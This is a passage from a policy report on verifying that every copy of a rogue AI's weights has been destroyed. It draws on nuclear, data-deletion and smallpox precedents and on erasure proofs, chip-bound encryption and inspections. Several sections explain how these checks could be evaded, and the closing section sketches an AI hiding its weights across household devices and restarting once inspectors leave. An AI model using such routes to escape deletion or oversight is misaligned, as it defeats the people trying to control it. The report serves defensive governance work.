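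In September 2008, three months after Switzerland finished destroying the first set of files, the IAEA warned at the end of its report on Libya that much of the Khan network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination", and that some of it concerned weapon design. Members of the network had also possessed documents on casting and machining highly enriched uranium that were more up to date than a related paper found in Iran. The agency could seal the paper originals in Libya, but Khan's digital files had no original whose removal would have made a difference.

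The designs were still less dangerous than weights would be. A bomb also requires uranium and workshops, and the IAEA's expert said that the pages he had examined in Bern did not contain everything needed to build a weapon.

### The newspaper's hard drives

In the summer of 2013 the Guardian had a copy of secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. British officials told the newspaper to hand over the files or destroy them, and threatened legal action. Alan Rusbridger, the editor, told them that other copies existed outside Britain and that the reporting would continue from there.

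On 20 July Guardian staff used angle grinders and drills to destroy the computers in the basement of their London office. Two technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched and took notes. The newspaper published an account of the destruction that August, and its New York office kept reporting on the documents.

The witnessing was hard to fault, because the government that demanded the destruction had sent its own experts to watch. The government knew that copies existed abroad, but it had no power over them. Nobody in London had hidden or forgotten anything that affected the outcome.

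The exercise had a small benefit, since it removed one place from which a foreign spy could steal the documents. Erasing one of several known copies of a rogue AI would have a similar benefit. But the state that erased it should get credit only for that copy, and the governments making the demand should not say that the AI has been destroyed.

### A signed assurance

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect data on Facebook users and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. He passed much of it to the company behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. After a newspaper reported this in December 2015, Facebook told everyone involved to delete the data and confirm in writing that they had. Cambridge Analytica assured Facebook that it had done so. Christopher Wylie, a former employee who had also received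 a request, later told the Observer that he only had to tick a box on a form, sign it and send it back.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, searched Cambridge Analytica's London offices in March 2018, a few days after Wylie's account appeared. In November the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told a parliamentary committee that the company might have deleted some of the data but had still held some that spring. Her office also found that Kogan had shared data with others, including a laboratory at the University of Toronto. It fined Facebook £500,000, and Denham criticised Facebook's weak follow-up.

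It is hard to tell why a deletion was incomplete. Someone at Cambridge Analytica may have kept data on purpose, or staff may have cleared the main database and overlooked the extracts and working files that analysts make every day. Facebook could not tell which, because it had only a signed assurance of deletion and no access to the company's computers.

In December 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its Facebook data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. The company was already insolvent, but the wording is a useful precedent for the harder things for a host state to destroy, such as models trained on the rogue AI's outputs, because it covers what was learned from the data as well as the data itself.

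### Smallpox

The smallpox virus copies itself inside living cells, so a laboratory that has such cells can restart a stock from one surviving vial. An inspector therefore learns as little from counting vials as from counting copies of a file.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. By then WHO had begun asking governments which of their laboratories still held the virus, and about 75 did. WHO asked these laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to one of a few approved centres. Many laboratories no longer needed the virus, and the risk of keeping it became plain in 1978, when Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox from the school's laboratory and died. By 1984 only two official stocks remained, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow,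 which later passed its collection to a laboratory in Siberia.

WHO generally accepted a written statement from a laboratory or its government that the stock had gone. It inspected the few places that kept the virus, mainly for safety, but it had neither the staff nor the authority to search everyone else's freezers. Most laboratories were probably telling the truth. Even so, honest people working carefully can miss something when there are enough of them. If each of n laboratories has an independent chance p of overlooking a vial,

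chance that nobody overlooks one = (1 − p)ⁿ

With 75 laboratories and p at 1%, the result is 47%. The calculation covers only laboratories that knew they had to look. A laboratory that had forgotten it ever worked with smallpox would not have been on the list.

On 1 July 2014, staff clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), near Washington, found old vials in cardboard boxes. Six of them, apparently from the 1950s, were labelled "variola", the scientific name for smallpox. The room belonged to a laboratory that the Food and Drug Administration had taken over from the NIH in 1972, and the boxes had stayed there. The CDC tested the freeze-dried contents, grew live virus from two of the six vials, and destroyed the vials in February 2015 with WHO observers present. When the NIH searched its other laboratories, it found more forgotten hazards, including the poison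 ricin in a box of samples apparently about a century old.

The United States led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, kept one of the two official stocks and had good reason to account for the rest, but its officials still missed labelled smallpox vials for more than thirty years. An unlabelled hard drive in a cupboard would be easier to miss. The AI's weights also would not decay as most biological samples do, although the drive may eventually fail.

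The Soviet Union may have deliberately hidden a stock of smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons organisation who moved to the United States in 1992, said the country had produced smallpox by the ton as a weapon in the 1980s, while Moscow held one of the two official stocks. His quantities are hard to confirm. If he was right, WHO was checking the safety of a declared collection in one institute while the army had a much larger supply elsewhere.

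Destroying the last vials of smallpox would no longer put the virus beyond reach. Scientists published its full genetic sequence in the 1990s. The sequence is about 186,000 letters long and, at two bits per letter, fits in roughly 46 kilobytes. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Rebuilding smallpox would require rare skill and DNA that reputable suppliers refuse to sell, but the world would now have to destroy a published file as well as the vials.

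### Hidden, forgotten or out of reach

An inspector who finds a copy of a rogue AI after the host state has declared them all destroyed needs to know why it survived. If the state hid the copy, the rest of its declaration is in doubt, whereas an oversight mainly casts doubt on the search. A copy in another country may not be the host state's fault.

Dates are often the best clue to concealment. The binders in Bern were older than the order to destroy them, the vials near Washington were older than WHO's appeal, and both bore accurate labels. But in Iraq, a committee gave instructions for hiding a weapons plant the day after the Security Council ordered disarmament. A copy of the weights made under a misleading name after the demand arrived would look like the Iraqi case. Dates can mislead, though, because an official who wanted to keep a copy could leave an automatic backup running and call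 the result an accident. That excuse is less believable if the freeze already required the state to stop its backups.

Copies overlooked by accident need a different response, because threats can make the problem worse, as they may have done in Iraq. The Swiss prosecutor had nothing to fear from reporting his find, and he did so at once. An agreement should give the same protection to anyone who reports a late discovery, and it should tell far more people what to look for than the Swiss cabinet did. This is easier with weights than with bomb designs, because a government could send every system administrator a hash and ask them to report any match without explaining what the file was. A hash check would miss altered copies and unplugged drives, so staff would still have to search storage areas by hand.

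Searching the host state will not find copies held elsewhere. The state can only say who it sent the file to, and its declaration should list those recipients. Inspectors would then have to approach the governments and companies listed, along with the developer, which may have kept the original.

Inspectors should also ask the governments that made the demand whether they hold copies. A foreign intelligence service may have learned that a state has the weights by breaking into its computers, and it may have taken a copy, as American agents copied files at the Tinners' home in 2003. A host state could reasonably refuse to erase its last copy while its accusers kept theirs. The accusers would have to admit to the break-in before they could promise to erase their copy.

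## Proving that a computer has been erased

IAEA representatives could watch Swiss officials destroy the Tinner family's papers and drives. An inspector who watches someone wipe a server, however, sees only a message on a screen, from software that belongs to the state or may be under the rogue AI's control. Since 2010 computer scientists have had a way to check a wipe without trusting the machine. This method can show that a computer holds almost nothing except the inspector's data, but not what the computer sent elsewhere beforehand. The known ways around that limit have to be in place before an AI escapes.

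### Filling the memory with noise

A proof of secure erasure relies on the fact that a memory of fixed size has only so much room. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed the method for small sensors that might carry malicious software. It has four steps:

1. The inspector's computer generates enough random data to fill the device's whole memory and sends it over.
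2. The device writes this data over everything it held before.
3. The device takes the last bits it received, at least 128 of them, as a key and uses them to compute a short digest of all the rest.
4. The inspector's computer, which knows the random data, computes the same digest and compares the two.

An ordinary hash would not work in the third step, because a cheating device could hash each piece of random data as it arrived, discard it, keep its old contents and still give the right answer. With the key coming last, the device has to store all the random data before it can start computing the digest. It can't save space by compressing the data, since random data has no patterns to exploit. A device that kept 100 bits of its old contents would be missing 100 bits of the random data, and its chance of guessing them would be about one in 10³⁰.

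In the simplest version, the device sends all the random data back, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumptions. Returning only the digest avoids sending the data a second time, but the inspector has to trust a standard cryptographic function.

The sensor in Perito and Tsudik's tests held 644 kilobytes. It took 59 seconds to receive the random data by radio and another 28 to compute the fastest digest they tried. Larger memories take longer:

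time to fill = capacity ÷ writing speed

An 8-terabyte drive that writes one gigabyte a second fills up in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Reading everything back to compute the digest takes about another 2.2 hours if the drive reads at the same speed.

Inspectors can shorten the read-back by asking for blocks at random, and the arithmetic is the same as for Libya's uranium drums. Perito and Tsudik give an example in which old data occupies 1% of the memory and the inspector checks 512 blocks. Their formula gives a 99.4% chance of detecting the old data, although the paper prints 99.94%. Model weights are easy to detect because they are so large. A one-terabyte model fills an eighth of an 8-terabyte drive, and 100 random blocks would all miss it about once in 600,000 checks. For a 60-gigabyte model on the same drive, 2,000 blocks would all miss it about once in three million checks, and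 the drive can read that many blocks in seconds.

### What the inspector has to assume

Perito and Tsudik assumed that the attacker was a program inside the device. That assumption fits an honest host state whose servers a rogue AI has taken over, since the AI might fake its own deletion and the test would expose the fake. It fits a dishonest state less well, because a state can alter the hardware, and Perito and Tsudik say no software test can succeed against an attacker who does that.

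The inspector has to know how much the device can store. A drive labelled as 8 terabytes that holds 16 could accept all the random data and keep the weights too. Even an ordinary solid-state drive contains more memory than advertised, because it needs spare cells to replace worn ones. If the spare area is 7% of the advertised capacity, an 8-terabyte drive has 560 gigabytes that ordinary write commands may not reach, and a trillion-parameter model stored at four bits takes about 500 gigabytes. A state would probably have to rewrite the drive's internal software to hide a model there, but a capable intelligence service might be able to do this. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group, lists this leftover capacity among the open research questions.

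The device must also get no outside help. A device still connected to a network can pass the random data to another machine, let that machine compute the digest, and keep the weights. Inspectors can usually prevent this by unplugging the cables. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that complete isolation is not strictly necessary. In its protocols, the inspector asks a series of quick questions and times the answers, so that help arriving over a slow link comes too late.

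The guarantees vary widely between protocols. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven of them on three small microcontrollers and found that none was best in every setting. One older design can prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. A newer one with 71 timed questions can guarantee that a device has erased 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes. The remaining 10% hardly matters on a sensor, but on an 8-terabyte drive it would be 800 gigabytes, so inspectors looking for model weights would need a much tighter guarantee.

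### Trying it on AI hardware

The engineering company Amodo Design has begun testing erasure proofs on the kind of machines that run large models. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments with NVIDIA's H200 processors. Sending random data to a full rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage would take two to three hours over a fast link, so the inspector sends only a short seed, from which the machine calculates the filler data itself. Each piece depends on earlier pieces, which makes it slow to recalculate. The processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed for an answer, but the design required at least 65,536 to recalculate any piece, so a machine that had deleted one to make room for model weights could not recreate it in time.

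Scaling up from these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. With 15 terabytes of disk storage, the job could take more than a day. An 8-terabyte drive rated at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160 megabytes a second. At that speed, it would take over 13 hours to fill instead of 2.2.

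Inspectors would also have to fill every device in a cluster at the same time, because otherwise someone could move the weights from disk to disk ahead of them. Network switches have their own memory, and samdorey has not yet worked out how to wipe it. The software that performs the wipe also needs some memory, probably less than a gigabyte in total. That is too small for a large model's weights, but an AI agent's notes and passwords would fit easily.

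### Shredding the drive

Shredding a drive avoids most of these difficulties. It destroys any hidden capacity along with the rest of the drive, requires no timing, and takes seconds. It also protects against a laboratory that examines the medium afterwards. Gil-Pons and colleagues say that these erasure protocols aim to remove malicious software and do not try to defeat advanced forensic recovery.

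The usual reference for disposing of data is Special Publication 800-88 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It grades methods as "clear", "purge" or "destroy". Clearing means overwriting data with ordinary commands, which prevents recovery with ordinary software. Purging should prevent recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory, and destroying should also leave the medium unusable. The publication includes a sample certificate on which the operator records the drive's serial number, the method, and who carried out and checked the work. The US National Security Agency requires shredders for solid-state drives to leave pieces no more than 2 millimetres across, and ISO/IEC 21964 grades shredders by the size of the pieces they produce.

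Recent flash chips store roughly 15 gigabits per square millimetre, so a laboratory that found some way to read a scrap 2 millimetres square could recover about 7.5 gigabytes. That could be an entire archive of secret documents, but it would be less than 1% of a one-terabyte model and useless without the rest.

Shredding costs the state its hardware, so it may resist if the drives are in a working hospital or bank. Processors usually don't need shredding, because their working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Inspectors would probably shred the drives that held the weights and use erasure proofs on equipment that is too expensive to destroy. Both methods produce a record of what happened to each device, identified by serial number. This is better evidence than the signed form that Facebook accepted, but it covers only the hardware that the state handed over.

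### Copying first and passing afterwards

An erasure proof establishes only what one device contains at one moment, and a longer key or a finer shredder would not change that. Suppose a technician copies the weights to a portable drive on Monday, and the inspector runs an erasure proof on the server on Tuesday. The server correctly passes, but it would also have passed if the technician had copied nothing, so the result gives no information about the portable drive.

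Cryptographers working on related problems accept the same limit. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes how the holder of a customised model can prove that it has correctly altered the model to forget certain data, without revealing the weights. The proof does not cover deletion of the old version, and the paper acknowledges that "an archival copy" may remain on the device. It offers a guarantee about use instead, requiring any later answer or update to refer to the approved version. Customers could keep a company to that version by demanding the proof with each answer, but a state running a hidden copy for its own purposes would not have to show its answers to anyone.

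### Certified deletion with quantum states

Someone can prove that they have given up information, provided they never held it as ordinary data. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) starts from the example of a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having held the key has lost any chance of reading what is inside, whereas someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy and could read it if the key ever came out. Quantum states are more like the safe, because physics rules out any general method of copying an unknown one.

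In their scheme the sender puts random bits into single particles such as photons, each in one of two encodings picked at random. The recipient doesn't know which encoding each photon has. Measuring a photon to match its encoding gives the correct bit, but measuring it the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender hides the message behind a mask computed from the bits in the first encoding, and uses those in the second only for checking.

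To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon in the second way and sends back the results, which are an ordinary string of bits. The sender compares them with the checking bits. If they match, the recipient must have ruined the bits that made the mask. A recipient who measured every photon in the first way to keep the message would have to guess the checking bits, and the chance of guessing 40 of them correctly is about one in a trillion.

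Broadbent and Islam base their proof on a form of the uncertainty principle. For n photons,

uncertainty about the first measurement + uncertainty about the second ≥ n bits

So a recipient who can predict the second measurement almost perfectly must know almost nothing about the first. Once the sender has a valid certificate, the sender can publish the key without revealing the message. A recipient who had the key and the photons together could read the message and still produce a valid certificate, so the key must stay secret until the certificate arrives.

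The scheme cannot help with a rogue AI already in a host state, because the weights there are ordinary data and there are no photons to measure. It would not have helped much even if the developer had used it from the start, because an operator has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who can read the decrypted weights can copy them. Certified deletion could only cover a sealed copy that nobody had opened, such as a reference copy held by an inspectorate.

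The practical obstacles are large even for that purpose. Broadbent and Islam's scheme can use each key only once, and *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) notes that the secret key must be at least as long as the message. A terabyte of weights would need at least a terabyte of key and trillions of photons. No existing device could preserve the photons' states for as long as the copy was in custody. In the original scheme only the sender can check the certificate, because the checking key must stay secret, so other governments would have to take the sender's word. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) describes later versions, including one that needs only ordinary communication between the parties, but these rely on unproven mathematical assumptions.

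### Weights that only certain chips can read

Ordinary encryption can achieve something similar if the key stays in a place from which nobody can copy it. Destroying the key then makes every copy of the encrypted file useless, including copies that no inspector has found. NIST accepts this method, known as cryptographic erasure, for drives that encrypt everything they store. The developer of an AI could apply it to the weights by tying them to particular chips:

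1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, which takes up only 32 bytes.
2. Each approved chip contains a private key of its own that never leaves it. The developer encrypts the 32-byte key separately for each chip.
3. An approved chip recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model.

A thief who took the encrypted file would have a terabyte of meaningless data. If the AI got out of control, inspectors would need to destroy the 32-byte key, any copies of it the developer kept and the private keys in the approved chips. They would have a definite number of objects to find, because chips have serial numbers and manufacturers record how many they make. That would allow something close to the material balance that ordinary files lack.

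In a MIRI paper, Scher and Thiergart propose chip-bound weights as a way for governments to know where a model is running. They expect that a determined attacker could physically extract a chip's private key unless manufacturers make the chips much harder to tamper with. A single extracted key would unlock the weights, and the thief could then copy them without restriction. A state with its own chip laboratories could buy or seize an approved chip and work on it for months in secret.

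The building blocks are already on sale. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that can produce a signed statement of the code they are running and whose memory even the operating system cannot read. A rogue AI that took control of the operating system on such a machine should still be unable to read its own weights. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, NVIDIA's version worked with only one processor at a time, but it now works on machines with eight. Eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each. To improve performance, however, the eight-processor version does not encrypt the links between processors, so a state that holds the machine might be able to tap them.

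*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes NVIDIA's protections and similar ones as still insufficient for monitoring chips owned by a highly resourced adversary. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, guarantee tamper-proof hardware against such an adversary. He would also have guards and cameras watch the machines. He doubts that rival governments would trust chips from a foreign supply chain, and a government might well suspect the manufacturer of keeping spare keys.

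Commercial practice makes the problem worse because developers run the same model on many kinds of hardware, and the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that handles them. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Anthropic was using NVIDIA, Amazon and Google chips across three cloud companies by late 2025, and that Google's chips did not yet support this kind of protection.

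### Keeping the weights in one building

Scher and Thiergart's other proposal is to keep a model's weights in the data centre that trained it, or in a handful of sites with very strong security. If the security held and the model went wrong, shredding the drives at those sites would destroy every copy. They rated the feasibility as medium and estimated that development would take one to five years. The proposal needs little new technology, but the security would have to withstand the people in charge, including the host government, which would be hard to achieve if that government is the party inspectors suspect.

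MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 restatement of the paper for general readers, keeps this proposal but leaves out chip-bound encryption. It describes monitoring every copy of a model as difficult but perhaps possible if developers can protect the weights from theft in a few data centres. It also warns that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a private key. The warning is about chips that report their own location, but it applies equally to chips that decrypt weights.

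Unlike an erasure proof, confinement can produce evidence about copies elsewhere. If inspectors' own equipment shows that only 10 gigabytes have left a building since training began, nobody has sent a 500-gigabyte model out over the wires. This total is less useful at a site that serves the public. A million tokens a second at about four bytes each is 4 megabytes a second, so 500 gigabytes of ordinary answers would leave in about a day and a half, and a thief could hide weights among them. Cankaya's design deals with this by recording a hash of all the traffic and having inspectors recompute random samples, which would show whether the answers came from the model. Someone would still have to search people for portable drives at the door.

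Scher and Thiergart also propose that developers keep a small but essential piece of the model, such as a single layer, at one monitored site while other data centres do the rest of the work. Destroying that piece would disable the copies everywhere else. One layer of a 60-layer model with a trillion parameters takes up about 17 gigabytes, which is easier to guard than the whole model. But Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who had recorded enough of the missing layer's inputs and outputs might train a replacement.

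All of these measures work only if the developer applied them from the beginning. They do not help with an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5.

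## Searching for copies the state has not declared

Even if inspectors confirm that the declared copies have been erased, they still have to look for any that the state left out. A stored copy is hard to find because a drive in a cupboard draws no power, gives off no heat and sheds no particles that a laboratory could analyse. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect secret AI training or undeclared data centres. Seven of them, including satellite images and energy monitoring, depend on buildings, chips or electricity use and would not detect an idle drive. Whistleblowers, financial records and inspections of developers would still be useful because they concern people and paperwork. Inspectors would mostly look for evidence that someone made a copy before looking for the copy itself.

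### Logs, invoices and foreign companies

A storage server can record each time an account opens a file, along with how much it read and from which machine. Copying the weights produces much the same entry as starting the model, since both read the whole file, but inspectors can compare the number of full reads with the number of times the model was started. If the operators started the model 12 times and the storage log contains 14 full reads, the state has two reads to explain. They may have been backups, in which case the backup system should have its own record of them. An administrator who can copy the file can often edit the log as well, and so could an AI that had taken over the server, so a log on a separate machine under someone else's control is much better evidence.

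Network equipment commonly records the source, destination, size and time of a transfer, but not its contents. Six hundred gigabytes leaving an office at night would stand out, but a transfer of the same size from a data centre that sends several terabytes of backups every night might not. Network logs also do not record drives that someone carried out of the building.

Purchase records are of little use for finding stored copies, because drives are cheap and every organisation buys them. They are more useful for finding preparations to run a hidden copy, which would require powerful processors. Running a copy would also require engineers, and payroll and travel records might show that several people who had worked on the AI later moved together to an unrelated ministry. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments could compare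 these with customs data, although a buyer can use a shell company to conceal its identity.

If a copy is stored with a cloud company abroad, nobody would notice the bill, because storing 600 gigabytes costs about $12 a month at a typical two cents a gigabyte. But the host state cannot alter the company's records, so an inspector who knew which account to ask about could learn when the file arrived and who downloaded it. The company could also compare the hash of the rogue AI's file with those of its customers' files, though this would miss altered and encrypted copies. Like the sellers of Libya's uranium, a foreign cloud company may have no reason to protect the host state, but its own government would have to permit or order the disclosure.

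### Examining seized machines

Many operating systems keep a list of the external drives plugged into them, often with serial numbers. If the list includes a drive missing from the state's declaration, inspectors can ask for that drive. Typed commands, file names and dates may also survive on a machine after someone has deleted the file they refer to.

Inspectors will often find large blocks of data that look random. Such a block could be an encrypted copy of the weights or an encrypted archive of tax records, and the state can show which by decrypting it. If the state says that nobody has the key, it should not object to inspectors erasing the block, since data that nobody can read is useless to its owner.

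Finding no trace of the AI on a machine is weak evidence that no copy was ever there, because a new drive has no history and a machine that the state's engineers reinstalled last month has only a month's worth. Inspectors should therefore treat an unexplained reinstallation as a gap in the record and check other records for the missing period.

### Interviews, informants and spies

Someone who knows about a hidden drive can lead inspectors to it even if it appears in no log. Iraq, for example, admitted to filling weapons with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel fled. Interviews work less well when the government controls them. *IAEA Safeguards* (Goldschmidt, 2008) describes interviews in Iran held months or years after inspectors asked for them, typically in a state-run office with several officials present and probably a state video camera. Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's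 safeguards department, considers such interviews worth very little. Inspectors looking for copies would do better to question the administrators separately on the day they arrive, and to ask about details they can check, such as who changed a password or which drive a backup went to.

Governments could also encourage people to report undeclared copies. Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards, anonymous reporting channels, legal support and cross-border protection. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money together received $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

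There would be no fine to share for a hidden AI, so the governments making the demand would have to fund the reward themselves. Paying anyone who hands in a copy would encourage people to make copies, so the reward should be for information about copies that already existed on a fixed date.

Informants would be harder to protect than to pay. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of large AI developers from their employers if they report catastrophic risks, but an official in a host state might face prosecution for revealing state secrets. The agreement should require the state to release its staff from secrecy rules on this subject alone, and other governments should offer informants and their families somewhere to live.

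Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a remedy. Interviewing everyone also makes it harder for the government to tell who talked. A state can reduce the risk of a leak by telling very few people. If each insider had an independent 2% chance of coming forward each year, the chance of a leak within a year would be 87% with 100 insiders and 6% with three.

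Foreign intelligence services may know where a copy is, but they rarely want to reveal how they know. Inspectors would then have to name a place without being able to show the state their evidence, and naming it would warn the state. In May 2003 the IAEA asked about a site at Lashkar Ab'ad in Iran that had appeared in press reports. Goldschmidt says that the equipment there, a pilot plant for enriching uranium with lasers, was dismantled that month and moved before inspectors got in that August. Moving a drive that holds a copy would take only minutes. Inspectors could give less warning by listing the suspected place among others and visiting several at once.

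### What inspectors could demand

Inspectors can enter only places that a state has agreed to open or that the Security Council has ordered it to open. In practice, the IAEA's standard agreements limited its inspectors to facilities that governments had declared (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites every year while it ran a large secret nuclear programme elsewhere. After they discovered the programme in 1991, the IAEA's member states negotiated the Additional Protocol and adopted it in 1997. Each state may choose whether to join.

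A state that joins the IAEA's Additional Protocol must tell the agency about nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the contents of buildings near its nuclear facilities, and its trade in certain equipment. Inspectors also gain complementary access, which they used in Libya. It lets them visit a place, including a military base, to check that it has no undeclared nuclear material or to resolve a question about the state's declaration. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for some visits within declared sites.

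In practice, IAEA inspectors lack the "anywhere, anytime" access that some people describe. The agency's founding statute promises access "at all times to all places and data and to any person", but Goldschmidt reports that its staff have not felt able to use that power. The Additional Protocol is narrower. According to the State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), it forbids inspectors to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Goldschmidt reports that inspectors who choose an undeclared place can at first only take environmental samples. They can make visual observations only if the laboratory results, which take months, leave the question open. He adds that the protocol sets no deadline for letting inspectors in and gives them no clear right to interview people or see original documents.

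These limits hinder a search for uranium less than a search for model weights. In February 2003 the IAEA asked to see a workshop at Iran's Kalaye Electric Company. Iran first refused, then opened part of the site in March but said it had no keys to one building. Inspectors got into the whole site in May but could not take samples until August, by which time the premises had been considerably altered. They still found particles of enriched uranium. Six months would have been more than enough time to remove every trace of a model file.

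Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council automatically grant the IAEA stronger temporary powers over any state that had broken its safeguards agreement. The state would have to answer questions and provide access within 24 hours. Inspectors could question people at their workplaces, record the interviews, examine original documents and travel in their own vehicles. The powers would end once the IAEA's board confirmed that the state had resolved the outstanding issues. The Council has never adopted the proposal.

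A 24-hour deadline for giving inspectors access would be a reasonable starting point for a rogue AI, even where the host state had done nothing wrong, because everyone would already know that a dangerous file had reached its territory. Someone could hide a drive within 24 hours, but payroll records, purchase records and logs take longer to forge convincingly, particularly if the state had already given inspectors hashes of its logs during the freeze. Inspectors should therefore use their access mainly to get to records and witnesses, and count finding a drive as luck.

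### Searching without reading the state's secrets

A search that could find any hidden copy could also read the state's other files, so even a government hiding no copies would have reason to resist it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security forces to attack his regime. They also note that fears for trade secrets are one reason the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspection system.

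Arms control uses managed access to let a state protect sensitive information during an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover equipment, remove papers and log off its computers during a challenge inspection, which another member state can demand at short notice. An inspector could still find tanks of mustard gas under these rules, but could not find a file on a computer that had been logged off.

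When the United States accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, it kept the right to exclude any activity of direct national security significance, and it alone decides what qualifies. States without nuclear weapons have no such right. A nuclear-armed host state would probably ask for the same exclusion, and granting it would prevent inspectors from searching any military server.

A better rule would require the state to disclose every drive but let it keep the contents of its files secret. Inspectors could connect each drive to an offline computer that both sides had examined. This computer would compare the files with the rogue AI's hashes and fingerprints and print only a list of matches. The state could enter its decryption keys without showing them to anyone, and both sides would destroy the computer's memory afterwards. Harack and colleagues propose verifying rules about AI with a much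 larger version, a data centre that rival governments have all checked and that can run computations without exposing private data.

Reading one thousand 8-terabyte drives at a gigabyte a second would take a single computer 93 days, but 20 computers could finish in under five. The state would want assurance that inspectors were not looking for other things, such as a military report whose hash a spy agency already had. Before starting, the inspectors could leave a sealed copy of their search list with a third party. After the search, the state could compare that copy with the list they had used.

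### Judging the state as a whole

None of these sources is sufficient alone, so inspectors would have to check whether they agree. The IAEA faced the same problem after Iraq and stopped judging states one facility at a time. Under its current approach, the state-level concept, it considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole (IAEA, 2014). It assigns each state an evaluation group under a country officer. According to IAEA training material, the group assesses whether the information is consistent, the picture of the nuclear programme is complete, and there is enough information to reach a conclusion.

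*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the IAEA's information into what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news reports, scientific papers and information from other governments. Analysts compare all three.

Suppose a host state says that the AI reached one university server on 3 May, that staff made two backups, and that no other copies exist. A foreign network operator should have a record of a transfer of the right size on 3 May. The server's log should show two backups, and the administrators, interviewed separately, should name the same two drives. If the foreign record is dated 20 April, inspectors would want to know where the file was for those 13 days.

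When one ministry keeps the logs, employs the witnesses and writes the declaration, agreement among them is weaker evidence. It also cannot rule out a copy that left no record, such as a drive that someone carried home unseen. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors can sometimes get around such gaps when an activity needs a scarce resource. For example, the more of a country's computing power they account for, the less remains for secret projects. This doesn't help with a stored copy, which uses only disk space.

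Even for nuclear material, which can be counted, the IAEA often does not conclude that a state has declared everything. According to a paper from NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, the agency draws its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only when it is sufficiently confident that the state's declarations are correct and complete. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

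Krawec assessed whether 24 of the IAEA's tools could be adapted to AI. She rated a public database of open sources as the most feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission. She gave voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating, and compulsory inventories of data centre hardware a low one because no international body has the authority to demand them.

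That ranking might change for a rogue AI. News reports are unlikely to mention a hidden drive, though a database could help inspectors date the AI's arrival. The hardware inventory would be more useful, since Krawec's version lists storage units as well as chips, and the demand on the host state could make the inventory compulsory. None of the three tools she discusses in detail was designed to find a hidden file.

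### Copies the government does not know about

Even an honest government may not know about every copy, though this report has so far assumed that the government knows and may or may not say. The Swiss cabinet, for example, did not know about the binders in its prosecutors' archive. A company may be storing a customer's encrypted files without being able to read them. A ministry, an intelligence service or a faction that expects to take power may be keeping a copy against orders.

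The AI may also have made copies that no person knows about. In a hypothetical example from Gruetzemacher, a rogue AI splits its weights among many household devices before responders contain it. A small program then monitors the news and restarts the AI across those devices when there are signs that the emergency measures are being relaxed. The AI would first need access to a great many devices, which Gruetzemacher thinks would take long-term planning and strong hacking or persuasion skills. In that case, weeks without activity would be little evidence that every copy had been destroyed, because the program would not restart the AI until the inspectors had finished.

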